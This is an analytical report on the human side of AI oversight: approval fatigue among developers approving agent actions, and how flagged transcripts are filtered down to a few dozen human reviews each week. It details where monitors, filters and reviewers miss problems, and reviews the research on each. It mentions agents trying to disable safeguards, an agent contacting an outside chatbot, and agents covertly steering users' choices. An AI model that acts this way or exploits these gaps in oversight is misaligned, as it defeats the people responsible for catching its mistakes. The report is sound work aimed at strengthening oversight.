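If a model closes the easy alerts, those left for people will be harder on average. Suppose 80 of every 100 alerts take two minutes each to review and the other 20 take 15 minutes each. Removing the 80 easy ones cuts the number of alerts by 80% but the review time by only 35%, from 460 minutes to 300. A manager who also cut staff by 80% would leave the remaining analysts badly overloaded.

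The new queue may also have advantages. A larger share of its alerts should be real, so each one is more worth checking and new analysts have more examples to learn from. The experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers would also become more willing to judge an alert real. Tsegai and colleagues did not test any of this, because no analysts reviewed the alerts that their systems escalated.

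People will probably pay little attention to alerts the model has closed, just as the busy students in the chemical plant rarely checked green lights. Random checks by a supervisor would help only if the model made mistakes fairly often. AIDA dismissed about 1,000 alerts in the test, and seven were related to the attack, so a random check of 100 would have about an even chance of finding at least one. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, the model would wrongly dismiss a real one about once every three days, among nearly 30,000 correct dismissals. A supervisor who checked 100 a day would probably find nothing for months. Inserting known attacks into the model's queue would expose the model's weaknesses much sooner, provided they resemble the attacks the centre faces.

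## Does this apply to people who review flags about AI systems?

Much of the evidence from hospitals and laboratories probably applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time, since they may see the same harmless request repeatedly. It applies less well to people who check suspicious transcripts at AI companies. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, only about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person after automated filtering, so most of the risk of missing a problem lies with the software. Researchers have barely studied either group. The largest field study covers programmers who review AI-written code, which is similar work but without a monitor or flags.

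### Two kinds of review

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A coding agent may edit files, install software and run tests. Before a risky step, such as deleting a folder, it can pause, show the command to the person who set the task, and go ahead only if she approves.

The other kind of review usually happens later. The company keeps a transcript of what the agent wrote and did, and an automated monitor scans it for signs of forbidden behaviour, such as an attempt to switch off a safeguard. A person then checks some of the flagged transcripts.

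In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They point out that the person who approves an action is usually also the person who wants the work done, so she has to guard against the agent's mistakes while pursuing her own goal. Their position paper draws on users' own accounts and on research into older kinds of automation. It gives good reasons to expect approval fatigue but does not measure how common it is.

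*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers did much of their oversight outside the approval prompt. They set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is reasonable if someone else wrote the tests, but much less so if the agent did.

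Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers they interviewed worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers. Interviews also cannot measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. Passi is an author of both papers, and Mitchell and colleagues rely on these interviews for several claims, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

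### How the work compares with wards, control rooms and security centres

| | Agent approvals | Flagged transcripts | Hospital ward | Control room | Security queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that matter | Unknown | Unknown | 1% on one children's ward | About half of conflict alerts at five air traffic centres | About 0.01% at one centre, counting only successful attacks |
| Time pressure | The agent waits for an answer | Usually days | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |
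| Independent evidence | Code and tests | Transcript and computer logs | The patient | Traffic display or plant readings | Network records |
| Feedback | Quick for obvious faults | Probably rare | Usually immediate | Usually quick | Often none |
| Kinds of flag | Many kinds of command | Many kinds of misconduct | Several vital signs and devices | Few for aircraft, many in a plant | Many |

Not knowing what share of flags are correct is a serious gap, because that share, the positive predictive value (PPV), is the best guide to whether people will stop responding. If 99% of an agent's requests are harmless, the laboratory results suggest that a busy developer will approve most of them without checking.

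She also has a reason to hurry, because a paused agent produces nothing and saying yes is the quickest way to restart it. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

Access to independent evidence may protect some developers. Air traffic controllers coped with alerts even though nearly half were false, probably because they could see the aircraft for themselves. Similarly, a developer who knows her program well can tell from a command which files it would delete. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts rely too heavily on AI just outside their field, for example when an agent writes in a programming language they don't know. The developer may then learn as little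 from the command as students who could not inspect the container learned from the red light.

Agents can also influence the people who approve their proposals. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. This figure alone does not measure the agent's influence, since people might have chosen many of those options anyway. Still, someone who relies only on the agent's own explanation has no independent evidence.

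Transcript reviewers have more time than security analysts, but in other ways their work is like handling a mixed queue of security alerts. One transcript may concern a database and the next a training run. If the monitor gives only a general score for suspicious behaviour, the reviewer must look for sabotage, deception and attempts to avoid monitoring at once. She may also never learn that a transcript she dismissed was evidence of a real problem.

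### How many flags reach a person?

Pistillo and colleagues put together the following weekly figures for Anthropic's most-used internal platform:

| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50–100 million (estimate) | 100% |
| Flagged by the monitor | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Reviewed by people | About 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

The flag rate comes from the Anthropic Institute's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026), and the 50 human reviews come from Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the number of flags and the rate of one or two per thousand. A rud.is blog post (2026) about the risk report adds that an automated second stage removes false positives, and that researchers in AI control,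 the study of how to contain untrustworthy models, review the 50 that remain.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (2026) that the company escalated 10 to 100 of every million transcripts from its coding agents for review. At Anthropic, people review at most one in a million. The comparison is loose, because a person did not necessarily read each escalated transcript, and the two companies may divide work into transcripts differently.

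Fifty transcripts a week is a light load by the standards of a security centre. Even if each took an hour, two people would each spend only 25 hours on them. The volume is therefore unlikely to wear these reviewers out, although the work may interrupt their research. They could still dismiss a real problem because real problems are rare, as happens in visual search.

### When the filter misses the problem

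A problem gets attention only if the monitor flags it, the filter passes it on and the reviewer recognises it. The overall share of problems caught is therefore

monitor's hit rate × filter's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate,

where each rate applies to the problems that reach that stage. Suppose that the monitor and the reviewer each catch 90% and the filter passes on only half. Together they catch about 40% of all problems. A perfect reviewer would raise this to just 45%, while a filter that passed on 90% would raise it to 73%. Training or resting the reviewer would be a poor use of effort if these were the true rates. Anthropic's actual rates are unknown, but language models that investigated security alerts in the usual ways missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

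Random checks of discarded flags would reveal little, as with security alerts that a model has closed. If there were 20 real problems among nearly 100,000 discarded flags, a sample of 50 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

A search can also miss a problem by leaving out the records that contain it. Anthropic says an investigation of incidents in its cybersecurity tests overlooked a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. The company found them in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Reviewers could not have found this incident in the transcripts that the first search selected.

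Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, human review would have taken about 77 working years, so automated review was the only practical choice. Claude identified the same four incidents. This is reassuring, but the test was small, and a method that finds all four known incidents could still have a true hit rate of about 40%.

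Sometimes the filter or monitor is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such case. Pistillo and colleagues cite another, in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A reviewer who receives no flags cannot tell whether nothing is wrong or the monitor is off.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has extended its offline monitoring, which examines transcripts after the event, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This closes some gaps in monitoring but should also produce more flags. If people still review about 50 a week, the filter will have to discard an even larger share.

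### Delays and sudden surges

Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. Anthropic can still learn from a mistake a week later, but a review that late can't stop an agent while it is making the mistake.

OpenAI responded much faster in an incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, in which an agent reached a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The reviewer started sooner than nurses on the Philadelphia wards typically reached a patient, so slow attention to the flag cannot explain the delay. The published times do not show whether the reviewer needed that long to understand the problem, get permission or shut the run down safely.

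A surge of flags could delay review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years, to clear. They accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Flags from one incident would probably have much in common, like the 1,100 or so alerts from a single attack at the supercomputing centre, so reviewers would not need to study each one separately. The greater danger is that a surge hides an unrelated problem, as an alarm flood can in a refinery.

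### Do reviewers of AI-written code become less careful?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. A reviewer could approve a submission, request changes or just comment.

When the researchers compared the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% less. The researchers also sorted all the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time:

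| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to the agents and inspected their code less. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. The AI submissions did not get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did.

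The rival explanation is that the code improved. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, they also found similar increases in approval for three different agents. They take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, but it would also happen if all three agents improved. Experience could also raise approval for a good reason, because a developer who gives an agent its tasks may learn which ones it does well and stop giving it the others.

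Yu and colleagues argue that better code would not explain the drop in comments, because a careful reviewer would keep inspecting as thoroughly as before. But a reviewer who inspects good code thoroughly may have nothing to write. The rise in approvals could also account for most of the drop. If approved submissions received no comments, the others averaged 1.40 comments each in the least experienced tenth (1.01 divided by 0.721). At the same rate, the most experienced tenth would average 0.81 comments per review, close to the 0.79 observed. This is an extreme case, since approved code surely received some comments, but it shows that the fall in comments adds little to the evidence from rising approvals.

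The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time spent waiting in the queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. A growing backlog would explain the delay and could also lead reviewers to approve more.

The reviewers in this study were deciding on code submissions, not flags from a monitor. Even at the end of the study, they did not immediately approve most submissions, whereas a security analyst may dismiss nearly every alert she sees. The study is therefore better evidence about growing trust in a source of work than about fatigue from false alarms. Reviewers who come to trust an agent's code resemble operators who stop checking for themselves when the alarm is silent.

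Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking on anyone who approves a long run of submissions. Long runs would be more informative in code review than in agent approvals. If reviewers approve 37% of submissions and each decision is independent, ten approvals in a row should almost never happen by chance. But if 99% of an agent's requests deserve approval, even a perfect reviewer has about a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row.

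### Can more requests for approval make an agent less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an automated guard that gives each proposed action a risk score and refers the riskier ones to a person. The test set contained 125 actions by coding agents, of which Turan judged 83 too risky to run without approval. Many were deliberately ambiguous or disguised. The penalty for missing one of the worst actions was 50 times that for a needless referral, so the policy with the lowest total penalty, ignoring reviewer fatigue, was to refer almost everything.

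Turan then assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, and that her hit rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50, she would catch half of the dangerous actions by her 75th review and only a fifth from the 90th onwards. Under this assumption, referring everything let more danger through than referring less:

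| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this decline instead of measuring it, so the simulation does not show that real reviewers decline in this way. The result depends heavily on how steep the decline is. If the hit rate fell a tenth as fast, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who received all 125 actions would miss only about 5% of the dangerous ones, assuming they were evenly spread. Having the guard refer fewer actions would then help little. The formula also does not let the hit rate recover after a break.

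The model represents tiredness more than a cry-wolf effect, because the reviewer's hit rate depends on how many actions she has seen, regardless of how many were harmless. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so a person who had learned to trust the guard's referrals would have had good reason to keep checking them. In ordinary use, nearly all requests may be harmless, which could make real reviewers' hit rates fall sooner or for a different reason.

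Even the PPV of such requests may depend on who judges them. Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. Human reviewers may disagree less, but a company must define a needless approval request before it can count how many it has.

### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include some medical devices and hiring software. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people overseeing these systems must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, and intervene or override the system when necessary.

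The requirement is not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The requirement will probably not cover most of the review described here, because a coding agent or an AI company's internal monitoring is not automatically a high-risk use.

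The requirement to guard against overreliance is sensible, but knowing about a bias does not give a reviewer the time or evidence to overcome it. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must do without addressing whether they realistically can do it. A hospital or an employer could appoint a qualified person, give her the power to override the system, and still send her more output than she can check.

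### Which studies are missing?

Apollo Research has tested automated monitors from both Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting faults into real agent transcripts and counting how many the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

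Pistillo and colleagues propose inserting known faults into all of the agents' activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. American clinical laboratories must already take a similar test, in which they process samples whose results the testers know but do not disclose. The method would probably overstate performance, because people and AI models may behave differently when they suspect a test. A company would also need to record which stage missed each fault, so that it knows whether to improve the monitor, the filter or the human review.

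A study of agent approvals could randomly vary the number of requests that developers receive over several weeks and the share that are dangerous. Researchers would plant the dangerous commands, and the system would block them even if a developer approved them. For code review, researchers could give new and experienced reviewers the same submissions with known bugs, so that improvement in the agents couldn't explain any difference between the two groups.

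Anthropic's reviewers receive flags that a model has summarised, so researchers should also compare people who read the summary with people who read the full transcript. Even a well-rested and attentive reviewer may miss a problem if the summary leaves out the step where the agent did something wrong.
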